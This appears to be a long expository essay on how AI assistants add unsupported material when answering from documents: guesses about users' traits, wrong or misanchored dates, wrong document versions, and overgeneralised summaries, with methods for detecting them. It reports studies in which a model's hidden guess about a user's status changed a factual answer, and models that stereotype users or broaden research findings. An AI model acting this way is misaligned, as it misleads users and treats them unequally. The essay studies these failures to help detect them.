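Models guess about people partly because they are good at it. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues gave language models real Reddit comments and asked them to infer personal details about the writers, such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was correct up to 85% of the time, and its top three guesses included the correct answer up to 95% of the time. It cost about a hundredth as much as having humans do the same work and took about a 240th of the time. Anonymising the text first did not prevent the inferences.

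According to *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of the field, the test covered 520 profiles and eight traits, and GPT-4 reached 85%. Human annotators had labelled the profiles, so the score measures agreement with them rather than with the people who wrote the comments.

Models also form a picture of the user they are talking to. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, found one inside LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. They worked in four steps:

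1. GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat wrote 13,900 conversations in which the user had an assigned age group, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status.
2. The researchers ran LLaMa2Chat on the conversations and recorded its activations, the numbers it calculates internally. Each layer of the model gives a list x of 5,120 numbers for each token.
3. For each category, such as "older adult", they trained a probe, a very simple classifier: p = σ(x · θ). Here θ is a list of learned weights, x · θ multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the results, and σ converts the sum to a probability between 0 and 1.
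4. They tested the probes on the fifth of the conversations that they had kept out of training.

The probes identified the right category 98% of the time for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for socioeconomic status. For these readings, the researchers had added "I think the age of this user is" (or the equivalent for another trait) to the end of the conversation, which encourages the model to guess. A second set of probes is more telling because Chen and colleagues trained them at the end of the user's last message, without the added prompt. These probes still scored between 91% and 96%.

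A probe can pick up information that the model never uses. To rule this out, Chen and colleagues shifted the activations towards one category or another and asked 30 questions for each trait. GPT-4 then matched the replies in each pair to their categories, and was right in 93% to 100% of cases. When asked about getting to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

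The timetable doesn't depend on the passenger's income, so a guess about the user had changed a factual claim. The reply contained no remark about the user that might have revealed the guess. Chen and colleagues supplied no source documents, and an assistant with the airline's timetable might have done better. Models also wrote their conversations, with instructions to make the trait show, so real users' traits are probably harder to infer.

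Researchers call this implicit personalisation, in which a model infers a user's background from hints and adapts its replies (*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, 2025). The inference can override what the user has said. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) gives the example of a man who tells Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, that he is male and later mentions clothing design, a stereotypically female hobby. For several groups, the models tested in the study kept inferring the stereotyped identity after the user had stated a different one.

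Developers can test their own assistants for this without looking inside the model. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses matched five-turn conversations. In one version, each of the user's turns hints at race, gender or age, for example by mentioning a food or a hobby, while the other version has no hints. Both end with the same request for five films, and the model always picks the most likely next token, so any difference between the lists is not due to chance. For a document-based assistant, the last question could be about a contract or a memo, and the answer should be the same in both versions.

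### Guessing and stating the guess

*Beyond Memorization* asked models for the guess, and Chen and colleagues read it from the activations, so neither experiment shows a model volunteering a guess in an answer. Hagar and colleagues and *ProText* do show this, since nobody had asked the models who a filing was for or whether the hunter was a man. The general causes of unsupported text presumably also contribute to this kind of speculation.

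A model can be good at guessing personal details without habitually stating its guesses. It might be able to guess Rahman's gender with 90% accuracy and still write "A. Rahman". A model can also write "he" after "hunter" without much skill at inferring such details.

For a document-based assistant, it is better to target the habit of speculating than the ability to infer what a document leaves unstated. That ability has legitimate uses, such as recognizing that a letter is a complaint when its author never uses the word. Some users will also ask for an interpretation, such as whether Rahman sounds disappointed in a memo. A good answer would be that the memo doesn't say, and that it uses neutral terms to report two clinics' requests to leave. This gives the user the evidence and lets them draw their own conclusion.

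### Microsoft's check for ungrounded attributes

In April 2025 Microsoft released an automatic check for this kind of error, the Ungrounded Attributes evaluator. An ungrounded attribute is a personal trait or emotional state that an answer ascribes to someone without support in the documents. A developer supplies the question, the answer and the source text. A model trained for the purpose then returns "true" if it finds an ungrounded attribute and "false" if it doesn't.

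Microsoft's documentation gives the rule as a truth table, in which the result is "true" only if the answer mentions an emotional state or a protected class and the source does not support it. An emotional state is a feeling or mood that the answer explicitly describes. A protected class is a social group whose members share some distinguishing attribute. Here is how the rule would probably apply to the eight faults in the summary of Rahman's memo.

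| Words in the answer | Flagged? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Mr Rahman" | Probably | Gender is usually a protected class |
| "who runs the trial" | No | A job is neither a protected class nor a feeling |
| "is disappointed with it" | Yes | An emotional state with no support |
| "will end on 11 December" | No | A date |
| "because" | No | A cause |
| "the form slows nurses down" | No | Attribution loss |
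| "Most clinics are unhappy" | Possibly | "Unhappy" is a feeling, but the clinics are organisations |
| "due on 4 March" | No | A date |

So the evaluator would miss at least five of the eight. It would also miss both patterns in the TikTok study, since "intended for legal practitioners" describes a document and attribution loss involves no personal trait. Microsoft reasonably built it to find one sensitive kind of guess, but a developer who reads "ungrounded" in the name might expect it to catch more. Microsoft encourages that expectation in one summary, which says the tool detects "fabricated or hallucinated information inferred from user interactions".

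The result covers the whole answer. If the developer deletes "Mr", "disappointed" and "unhappy", the summary should pass with both wrong dates still in it. According to the notes in the source code, *UngroundedAttributesEvaluator.cs*, the tool also ignores images and checks only the last turn of a longer conversation.

Those notes also describe the rule slightly differently. In them, the tool checks whether the answer is ungrounded, and then whether it contains information about a protected class or an emotional state. Taken literally, that could flag an answer that gets a date wrong but describes a well-supported feeling. The truth table requires the feeling itself to lack support, which is more sensible.

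### OpenAI's rule for guesses about speakers

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety report published with a model that accepts audio input, divides guesses about a speaker into two categories. Ungrounded inference means guessing something that could not be determined from audio alone, such as intelligence, religion or occupation. Sensitive trait attribution covers traits that plausibly could be, such as accent or nationality.

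OpenAI trained the model to refuse questions such as how intelligent a speaker is, and to hedge its answers to questions such as what accent a speaker has, with replies like "Based on the audio, they sound like they have a British accent." On a test that combined both kinds of question, correct handling rose from 0.60 in an early version to 0.84 in the released one, which still mishandled about one request in six. The training did not remove the underlying ability. *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* (2025) showed that GPT-4o could infer a speaker's gender and emotional state from their voice.

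The distinction carries over to documents fairly well. A five-sentence memo couldn't establish how intelligent Rahman is, so an assistant should decline to say. The memo can plausibly settle whether 03/04 means 3 April, so a hedged answer is right. Rahman's role falls in between, because a memo could easily state it but this one doesn't. The assistant should say that the role isn't given.

A bigger difficulty is that OpenAI's test measured how the model responded when asked for a guess, whereas nobody asked whether Rahman was a man. A model could refuse every request for a guess and still write "Mr Rahman" in a summary, so a high score is weak evidence that an assistant won't volunteer guesses.

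In its system card for the o3 and o4-mini models, OpenAI (2025) extended the term "ungrounded inference" to any conclusion that the user's image or text does not justify. Its examples are the questions "who is more dangerous?" and "what job does she have?" asked about a photograph. o3 scored 0.99 on ordinary requests and 0.92 on requests designed to trick the models, while o4-mini scored 0.95 and 0.81.

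OpenAI's later system cards no longer report a score for ungrounded inference. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) introduced a new set of image tests on subjects such as hate, extremism and self-harm, but none on ungrounded inference. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses tests from the same set. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), which covers newer voice models, lists sensitive traits among the subjects that human testers probed but gives no score. OpenAI may still run the older test internally.

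The GPT-5.6 card still includes a related test for the effects of guessing about the user. In the version OpenAI described for o3, the user gives a name, such as Brian or Ashley, and asks for something like a fairy tale. Another model checks whether the replies to typically male and typically female names differ in ways that reflect harmful stereotypes. This could catch an unstated influence like the one on the Hawaii flights, but only for gender and mostly in creative writing.

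OpenAI also deliberately guesses whether users are under 18. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model follows stricter rules on subjects such as sexual content and self-harm when a user is "known or predicted to be under 18". A wrong prediction can restrict an adult needlessly, but making no prediction could expose a child to harm. Writing "Mr Rahman" has no such justification, because the reader loses nothing if the assistant leaves out the "Mr".

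## How dates get changed, and how to catch it

Two of the eight faults in the summary of Rahman's memo were wrong dates. A wrong date rarely looks wrong, since "11 December" looks as plausible as "20 March". But a checker can often verify a date by calculation, unlike a guess about somebody's mood.

### Misread digits and swapped months

Sometimes an assistant miscopies a date, for example by reading 1986 as 1966 in a poor scan. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on scanned US Treasury records, describes a similar error with an amount of money. The correct figure was $6,679,298,407.45, but the 8 was so faint that it looked like a 6. Of 30 attempts, 16 gave the figure with a 6 and only 11 were right.

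Three separate calculations from other figures in the record showed that the correct digit was 8. Dates can seldom be checked in so many ways, but a weekday helps. Rahman wrote "Thursday 12 March 2026", and that day was a Thursday. If a program misread the 12 as 13, or 2026 as 2025, the weekday would no longer match.

An assistant can read every digit of 03/04/2026 correctly and still get the date wrong by swapping the day and month. The notation is ambiguous only if the day is 12 or lower, which is true of 12 × 12 = 144 dates a year. Twelve of those, such as 03/03, stay the same when swapped, which leaves 132 ambiguous dates, or 36% of the year. A developer who tests an assistant only on dates after the 12th will not see the problem.

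Some tests of date skills can't detect a swap either. In *Date Fragments*, Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025) asked models which date falls 10,000 days before 5/4/2025. They accepted both 18 November 1997, which is right if the starting date is 5 April, and 17 December 1997, if it is 4 May. Accepting both is fair when the model has only the question, but a document often contains more evidence. For example, a single "25/03" elsewhere in the file shows that its author puts the day first.

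### Relative dates counted from the wrong day

The assistant counted the memo's "next Friday" from the day of the question instead of the memo's date. The same error can happen with "last quarter" or "three years ago" in any document read long after it was written.

Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, measured how well six models handle relative years. They took 3,000 questions that ended with a year and replaced the year with an expression such as "5 years ago", counting back from the year each model gave as the current one. They also checked that the models could do the subtraction. Even so, the models gave wrong answers to between 28% and 50% of the questions they had answered correctly with the year written out. For GPT-4, the figure was 30%.

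This method probably exaggerates the effect. It counts questions that went from right to wrong but not those that went from wrong to right, so ordinary inconsistency also gets counted as a loss. The models answered from memory, without documents, and all are now old. Still, a model that can calculate a year and answer a question about that year separately may fail when it has to do both at once.

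### Dates that the document leaves out

An assistant can also mistake a document's date for the date of an event in it. Rahman's memo doesn't say when the two clinics asked to leave. An assistant might well have written "On 12 March, two clinics asked to leave", because 12 March is the most prominent date in the text, but the requests could have arrived weeks earlier. Newspapers often report events from the previous day or month, and laws often take effect some time after publication.

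When a passage gives only a quarter or a day, the model can also easily add a year, either from its training or the current one. The added year may even be correct, as when a summary added 2014 to the Booker Prize shortlist.

Wallat and colleagues also deleted the year from their questions. The models still gave the original answer to between 51% and 60% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. Some of those questions have only one possible answer, whatever the year. Others become ambiguous, and the researchers suggest that a model should then list all the valid answers or ask for clarification. They suspect that models often pick the most common answer instead.

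Models' answers rarely include a question to the user. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026) tested models on vaguely worded financial questions. In part of the test, a lookup tool returned a sparse record with a figure other than the one the user needed. Only 1 of 162 answers included a question to the user. The gaps in those records went well beyond missing years, but a missing year also calls for asking the user.

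### Remembered dates

A museum leaflet might misprint the date of the Battle of Hastings as 1065. If a visitor asks what date the leaflet gives and the assistant answers 1066, it has replaced the written date with one from its training. The correct date probably helps the visitor, but it would hide the misprint from a proofreader using the assistant to check the leaflet.

Language models recall most dates less reliably than 1066. In *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on 2,003 facts that were true for a limited period, such as Barack Obama's presidency. They compared the probability each model assigned to the answer "Barack Obama" after "In 2011, who was the president of the USA?" and after "In 1998, who was the president of the USA?" The five best models assigned the answer a higher probability with the correct date in 72% to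 83% of such comparisons.

But even the best model favoured the correct date in every comparison for only 6% of individual facts. The test was strict, because each fact had an average of 11 correct dates and 74 incorrect ones, and one wrong comparison was enough to fail. The models are also old, but the result suggests that a model can be accurate about a fact and only roughly accurate about when it was true.

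Exact days are especially risky. When Wallat and colleagues asked for the date of a historical event, accuracy was 27% to 75% lower for the exact day than for the year. A reader may also trust "14 June 1987" more than "1987" because the exact date looks as if it came from a source.

Neither study gave the models documents, so neither shows how often a remembered date displaces a written one.

### A test with 644 customs documents

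An assistant can copy a date correctly from a document that doesn't apply to the question. Organisations keep old contracts, price lists and policies next to the new ones, and an old version is still the right source for questions about its own period. In *Time Present and Time Past*, Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) call the task of finding the right version "version resolution". They built a test for it, TIDE, with 3,050 questions about 644 official customs documents that Bangladesh issued between 1969 and 2025. The documents mix Bangla and English, and 97% of them give dates in both the Bangla and Gregorian calendars.

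Nine models answered the test questions under three conditions: from memory, with up to ten clauses found by search, and with the documents each question was written from. Here are the results for GPT-5.2, which had the best average when given the right documents.

| Task | Questions | From memory | With search | With the right documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the right order, code or date from four | 354 | 69.6% | 84.5% | 91.9% |
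| Find a value in one named document | 562 | 41.8% | 87.7% | 86.6% |
| Decide whether a statement is accurate | 498 | 58.6% | 83.7% | 80.3% |
| Find the value in force on a given date | 363 | 46.4% | 66.7% | 75.3% |
| Put undated changes in order | 207 | 25.7% | 31.4% | 66.2% |
| Explain why a policy changed | 487 | 28.0% | 48.6% | 61.0% |
| Find the value in force at, say, "three years later" | 463 | 11.1% | 32.4% | 59.7% |
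| Answer correctly despite a misleading introduction | 116 | 1.8% | 21.5% | 26.7% |
| Average of the eight tasks | | 35.4% | 57.1% | 68.5% |

A panel of three model judges decides whether the model's answer has the right meaning. An answer that contradicts even one date in the reference answer can't meet that standard.

- If n = 0, the score is 1 for the right meaning and 0 otherwise.
- If n = 1, a wrong or missing date scores 0. The right date with the wrong meaning scores 0.5, and getting both right scores 1.
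- If n is 2 or more, the score is 0.5 × m/n, plus another 0.5 if all the dates and the meaning are right.

If the correct answer is "15% from 1 July 2019", then "15% from 1 July 2018" scores 0, although the rate is right, while "10% from 1 July 2019" scores 0.5. This is harsh on an assistant whose user only wanted the rate, but it stops a model from getting credit for a rate attached to the wrong period. The percentages in the table are stricter still because they exclude partial marks.

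Those partial marks help explain GPT-5.2's 59.7% on relative dates, which they would have raised by 8.8 points. If every question in that task had a single date, about 18% of the answers, or over two-fifths of the failures, had the right date and the wrong rule. In those cases the model did the calendar arithmetic correctly but failed to use the result. The questions also supplied the anchor date, so the task doesn't test for the error in the memo, where the assistant counted from the wrong day.

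Other models beat GPT-5.2 on some tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68.0% on relative dates, and Kimi-K2.5 led on misleading introductions with 27.6%, though that task has only 116 questions, so its lead over GPT-5.2 is about one question.

In the misleading-introduction task, the prompt begins by confidently stating the wrong version of a rule, as if a user had pasted in an old one. Sobhani and colleagues describe a low score as a failure to detect that the supplied version doesn't apply. They also conclude that models tend to follow their memory over the text they are given. The task doesn't show this, because the wrong version is in the prompt, not in the model's memory. The results are still worrying, because all nine models gave the wrong answer more than 70% of the time even when they had the right documents.

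Models also had trouble identifying what was wrong with an inaccurate statement. With the right documents, they flagged an average of 91% of the altered statements but correctly identified the altered detail in only 49%. They also flagged some accurate statements. If there were 257 altered statements and 241 accurate ones, which fits the published percentages, GPT-5.2 flagged 86 of the accurate ones, more than a third.

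TIDE covers one area of law in one country, and its search step matched passages by meaning without considering dates. A model wrote the questions, and two experts who checked them rated about 95% as factually correct, so a perfect score may not be possible. But faulty questions can't explain most of the gap between the 87% score for a value in a named document and the 60% score for a value at a relative date.

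### Similar statements from other years

Financial reports cause similar trouble because each year's report repeats the headings and much of the wording of the last. Mansouri, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *FinRank*, point out that even a numerically correct answer can rest on evidence from the wrong period. Models can also mix up two relevant years. In an example from *Fin-RATE* (2026), a model found the right percentages, 70% for 2022 and 65% for 2023, but swapped the years, which turned a fall into a rise.

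The AI company Seekr tested how much similar documents interfere by giving two models 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements in three conditions (Sugue, 2026, *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval*).

| What the model received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct statement | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| The correct statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0% | 87.5% |
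| Whatever a search of all the statements returned | 37.1% | 30.4% |

Llama gave eight fewer correct answers when similar statements were added, and Qwen gave four fewer. Llama's drop is hard to attribute to chance, but Qwen's could be due to chance. Extra text can also lower accuracy by itself, and Sugue mentions no comparison with unrelated documents of the same length. But Seekr traced which source shaped each answer, and reports that the models sometimes used the wrong year's statement when the right one was available.

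The search caused far more errors. Seekr attributes most of the difference between the first and last conditions to retrieval picking the wrong record. The last row covers only questions the models answered, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others, but a fall of about 60 points is too large for that to matter much. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at ignoring a similar statement, but they still can't use a statement that the search didn't return.

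### How much tokenisation explains

Some researchers trace date errors to the way models split text into tokens. The tokens of a date often cut across its parts. For example, a tokeniser, the program that does the splitting, may turn 20250312 (12 March 2025) into "202", "503" and "12", so that the second piece contains the end of the year and the whole month. Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao measure the damage with a fragmentation ratio:

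F = 0.10 × split + 0.10 × delimiter + 0.05 × (N − N_b) + 0.30 × θ

Here "split" is 1 if the tokeniser breaks up the year, month or day, and "delimiter" is 1 if it loses a separator such as a slash. N is the number of tokens and N_b is the number in an ideal split. θ is 0 if the two sets of tokens are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

The date 27 October 1606, written 10271606, would ideally be split into the tokens "10", "27" and "1606", but Llama 3 splits it into "102", "716" and "06". Both splits have three tokens, but none match, so F = 0.10 + 0 + 0 + 0.30 = 0.40.

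Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao link heavy fragmentation to accuracy drops of up to ten percentage points on uncommon dates, such as those in the distant past or the future. But models also see fewer such dates in training, which could lower accuracy however the tokeniser splits them. Their own results suggest that other factors matter more than fragmentation, and that larger models learn to put the pieces of a date back together. Five Qwen2.5 models of different sizes split dates in the same way, yet accuracy on date arithmetic rose from 31% for the smallest to 51% for the largest, and accuracy on questions about a date in a passage rose from 10% to 48%.

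The effect also depends on the language. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 20 models on 15,000 questions in English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa. The correlation between fragmentation and accuracy on date arithmetic was −0.97 in Hausa, −0.89 in Arabic and −0.17 in English. A correlation of −1 would mean that accuracy falls in a straight line as fragmentation rises, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Squaring these correlations shows that fragmentation could account for 94% of the differences in accuracy between models in Hausa and 3% in English.

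In English, accuracy instead correlated with how neatly the model's internal activations arrange years in order, with a correlation of 0.77. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues suggest that models see so many split-up English dates in training that they learn to handle them.

The amount of token splitting can't explain why models do worse in Hausa, because by the study's own measure every model listed splits ordinary English dates more severely than Hausa ones. A model trained on little Hausa would probably struggle with Hausa dates however they were split. The scores also don't fit the study's grouping of languages neatly, since GPT-4o scored 71% in Arabic, which the study treats as a low-resource language, and 54% in English.

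For an assistant that works with English documents, tokenisation is therefore at most a minor cause. It could contribute to a miscopied date or a failed calculation, but it can't explain why an assistant counts from the wrong day or accurately copies a figure from the wrong document, such as last year's statement.

### Comparing the dates in an answer with the source

General-purpose detectors check whole claims against the documents, but a checker built for dates can also do arithmetic. It needs six steps:

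1. Record the day on which each source document was written and the day on which the assistant answered.
2. Extract every time expression from the source and the answer, together with the event it belongs to. HeidelTime, a rule-based program from Heidelberg University, can find the expressions. A language model can also do this, and it is more useful for naming the events.
3. Convert the expressions to a common format. In TIMEX3, a standard for tagging expressions of time, 20 March 2026 becomes "2026-03-20", and 3 April without a year becomes "XXXX-04-03".
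4. Resolve relative expressions. Those in the source count from the day its author wrote it, and those in the answer count from the day of the answer.
5. Match the events in the answer with the events in the source and compare their dates.
6. If the source allows more than one date, keep them all and flag the ambiguity.

Ordinary calendar code should do the counting in step 4. A model that has today's date in its instructions might count "next Friday" from December, as the assistant did, and the two wrong dates would then match. A TIMEX3 tag holds only one value, so the checker has to store the alternatives separately.

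For the comparison in step 5, let S be the set of days that fit the source and A the set of days that fit the answer. There are four possible results:

- Supported: every day in S is also in A, so the answer is right whichever day the author meant.
- Contradicted: S and A have no day in common.
- Undecided: they overlap, but S also contains days outside A.
- Unsupported: the source gives no date for the event.

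Here is the result for the memo, with the two dates from the faulty summary and three other possible answers.

| Event | Days that fit the memo | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the trial | 13 or 20 March 2026 | "11 December" | Contradicted |
| End of the trial | 13 or 20 March 2026 | "20 March 2026" | Undecided |
| End of the trial | 13 or 20 March 2026 | "in March 2026" | Supported |
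| Deadline for reports | 4 March or 3 April 2026 | "4 March" | Undecided |
| Clinics' requests to leave | No date given | "12 March" | Unsupported |

The same rule catches an invented year. If a document contains only "3 April", the date could be in any year, so an answer with "3 April 2025" counts as undecided.

A useful flag includes the evidence, as in "Rahman wrote 'next Friday' on Thursday 12 March, which could mean 13 or 20 March." An answer that already includes this information should pass, even if it adds that 20 March is more likely.

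If the author writes "are due" for the deadline, the checker can also rule out any day before the document was written. That leaves only 3 April, so "4 March" becomes a contradiction. This rule fails when the author has made a mistake, so the checker should report when it uses the rule.

### Date errors that a comparison misses

The checker depends on matching the right events between the two texts. If it only checks that the same dates appear in both, it will pass the swapped percentages from *Fin-RATE*, since both years are in the source. Matching is also hard in a long file with several deadlines or two trials of similar forms.

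Comparing an answer with its source text can't catch a mistake already in the text. If a scanning program has turned 1986 into 1966, the answer and the text will agree. Checking whether a stated weekday matches its date can catch some of these errors, but somebody has to look at the original page to find the rest.

It also doesn't show whether the assistant used the right document. An answer with figures from the 2022 statement will match that statement even if the user asked about 2023, so the checker also has to compare the period the document covers with the date in the question. This takes some care with financial years, which can differ from calendar years. The US government's 1945 financial year began in July 1944, so a payment from autumn 1944 belongs in the 1945 accounts.

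Some claims about time contain no date to extract. Microsoft's corrected answer about the interest rate, for example, implies that the rate applies now. Words such as "currently", "still" and "recently" cause the same problem. A vague answer can also pass when it shouldn't, since "The trial ends in 2026" counts as supported but would be useless to a clinic that needs to know which week to stop using the form.

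### Storing dates and choosing the right version

A developer can prevent some of these errors by storing dates with each document, such as the day the author wrote it, the period it describes, and the first and last days it applied. Separate labels make it harder to confuse a publication date with the date of an event. The search step should attach the labeled dates to every chunk.

The model also needs today's date, or it can't tell whether a deadline has passed. But if today's date is the only one in the instructions, the model may count "next Friday" from it. The instructions should give both today's date and the document's date, with labels such as "Today is 6 December 2026" and "A. Rahman wrote this memo on 12 March 2026". A program can also write the calculated date next to the original words before the model receives the text, as in "next Friday [13 or 20 March 2026]". Wallat and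 colleagues found that rewording questions along the lines of their tests gave a relative improvement in performance of up to 55%, though again without documents.

For laws, contracts and price lists, the system can filter by validity period. If a question concerns day t, it keeps only the versions for which

first day ≤ t ≤ last day

Suppose one customs order applied from 1 July 2019 to 30 June 2022 and another has applied since. The older order covers goods imported in May 2021, no matter when someone asks about them. A search by meaning can't reliably pick the right one because the two orders have almost the same wording.

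Seekr's results give a rough idea of the possible gain. A filter that always left only the correct statement would recreate the condition in which the two models scored 95.0% and 92.5%, instead of 37.1% and 30.4%. Real filters will do worse because they depend on correctly entered dates, and a wrong entry removes the right document without any visible sign. Sobhani and colleagues expect that a search step that accounts for dates would narrow the gap in TIDE, but they didn't test one.

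Filtering whole documents can also remove too much. An amendment may replace one clause and leave the others in force, so legal texts need validity dates for each clause. Answering a question about how a rule has changed requires all the versions.

Official statistics need a different rule, because a later publication may correct an earlier figure. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), another test based on US Treasury documents, tells agents to prefer the latest revision when several documents report the same figure, unless the question names a particular date or document. Without that exception, applying the rule to customs duties would give the importer from May 2021 the wrong rate.

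## Unsupported causes, generalisations and other conclusions

The invented "because" in the summary of Rahman's memo is one of several kinds of conclusion that an assistant can add to what its source says, as the table below shows. The medical examples come from Peters and Chin-Yee (*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, 2025), and the television example from Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (*DIAL-SUMMER*, 2026).

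| Added conclusion | What the source has | What the summary has |
|---|---|---|
| Invented cause | The trial ends next Friday, and Dr Lee says the form slows the nurses down | The trial will end because the form slows nurses down |
| Association turned into a cause | Each healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of diabetes | Each healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk" |
| General rule from a limited finding | At two doses, the drug dulaglutide beat a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with diabetes | It is "an effective and safe treatment option" for them |
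| Inflated quantity | Two of five clinics have asked to leave | Most clinics are unhappy |
| Cautious result made firm | A procedure "was safe and could be performed successfully" | It "is a safe and effective treatment option" |
| Two passages joined | An assistant suggests *Young Sheldon* on Netflix, and the user only has Peacock | The assistant suggested *Young Sheldon* on Peacock |

*When Citations Mislead?* (2026), a test of hallucination detectors on legal text, adds two examples: attributing a legal standard to the wrong case and overstating what a statute permits. Either error can change a legal analysis while the text still sounds right.

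Invented causes are easy to miss because writers often put two facts side by side to suggest a link. Rahman mentions the two clinics' requests just before Dr Lee's complaint. The complaint may explain the requests, or Rahman may have put them together only because both are news about the trial. *PragReST* (2026), a study of how models understand implied meaning, has a separate label for misjudging whether an unstated link between events is justified.

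### Circumstantial inference in summaries of conversations

People in a conversation leave out what they both already know, so anyone who summarises it has gaps to fill. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) uses the term "circumstantial inference" for a statement that a model bases on circumstantial rather than direct evidence in the conversation. In one dialogue, Greg calls Betsy "honey" and asks her to collect Johnny from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son".

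In another example, Peyton has been asking for a video game, and Cameron replies, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." The summary describes Peyton as Cameron's daughter, which Ferracane and colleagues consider plausible. But Greg also used "honey" for someone who seems to be his partner, so Peyton could be Cameron's partner.

In the study, GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a small open model, summarised chats written by linguists (from the SAMSum collection) and spoken conversations (from DialogSum). Two fact-checkers marked every part of a summary that distorted the dialogue or had no support in it, and a linguist on the team sorted the errors by type.

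About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained an error. Circumstantial inferences made up roughly 38% of the two newer models' errors, but only 1% of those made by BART, an older and smaller model trained specifically to summarise. Logical errors, such as putting events in the wrong order, made up over half of the older models' errors and 17% of the newer models' errors. The newer models followed the conversations better, and a larger share of their errors were plausible additions.

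Automatic detectors did badly on these summaries. Ferracane and colleagues measured them by balanced accuracy:

Balanced accuracy = (share of faulty summaries flagged + share of sound summaries passed) / 2

Four established detectors scored between 40% and 50% on summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca, where guessing would score 50%. ChatGPT scored 60% to 62% on these summaries and 72% to 73% on summaries by older models when asked directly whether a summary was consistent with the dialogue. The best method reached 70% by using a separate prompt for each type of error and then rating the evidence for each suspect phrase. The separate prompts helped most with circumstantial inferences. But the method was poor at locating errors of any type. It found 31% of the unsupported phrases, and only 36% of the phrases it flagged were unsupported.

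Both models are from 2023, so these rates are out of date. In the closest later study, by Ramnath and colleagues, annotators checked 192 summaries that Llama 3.3 70B had written of conversations between people and a chatbot, and found at least one hallucination in 70% of the summaries. The study counted more kinds of error, including conversational turns in the wrong order, and applied a harsher standard, so the higher rate doesn't mean the problem has tripled.

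One of its categories covers explanations that the summary adds, such as a reason for what a speaker said. These mostly appeared at the end of the summary, where the model tended to add its own comment. As judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both had a balanced accuracy of about 73% on added explanations, but 55% and 52% on changes of meaning, which include exaggeration. Those scores are little better than guessing. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the models accept such changes more readily than their annotators did. If so, a model judge is more likely to catch an added reason than an exaggeration such as "most clinics".

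### Overgeneralised summaries of research

Peters and Chin-Yee tested ten models on 4,900 summaries, of which 4,300 were of abstracts from leading scientific and medical journals and 600 were of full medical articles. They looked for three ways in which a summary can broaden a finding:

- It drops the quantity or the group studied and makes a statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective". Linguists call this a generic.
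- It changes a result from the past tense to the present.
- It turns a description into a recommendation.

A summary counted as overgeneralised if it contained a conclusion of one of these kinds and the original text contained none. The researchers did not assess whether the evidence would have justified the broader claim. The table gives the results for the newer models on 100 medical abstracts. The prompt for the second column included the instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies".

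| Model | Overgeneralised, plain request | Overgeneralised, request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 8 |

Twenty of the abstracts already contained a broad conclusion, so a model could overgeneralise only the other 80. LLaMA overgeneralised 71 of those, or 89%.

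Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more common in every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across models, it raised the odds of a broad conclusion by a factor of 1.90 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The effect is only just significant by the study's own standard (p = 0.020, threshold 0.025), and it varies greatly between models. The article mentions increases of up to 15 percentage points, but its tables show a much larger one for DeepSeek. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but haven't tested, that telling a model to avoid inaccuracies may make inaccuracies more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant then think of one.

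For full articles, the study compared summaries by three of the models with those written for doctors by human experts in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The paper's abstract describes the models' summaries as "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalisations. This is based on an odds ratio of 4.85, which compares the two groups' odds, p / (1 − p), where p is the share of summaries containing a broad generalisation. If 40% of the human summaries contained one, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 76% of the models' summaries did, which is less than twice as many. The article also reports a figure of "39 times" for LLaMA 3.3, although broad generalisations appeared in 20% of the original abstracts and 89% of the model's summaries.

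The models still did clearly worse than the experts, but this comparison included no Claude models. Claude's summaries of abstracts were not significantly broader than the originals.

The results also depend heavily on verb tense. Peters and Chin-Yee break the numbers down by type for the four older models, and in every condition the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that changed from past to present tense. This follows from the definitions, since a generic is itself in the present tense. Some of these changes are slight, as when an abstract's finding that coffee "did not result in" significantly more extra heartbeats of a certain kind became "does not significantly increase" in the summary. Others lose much more information. The dulaglutide summary dropped the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo.

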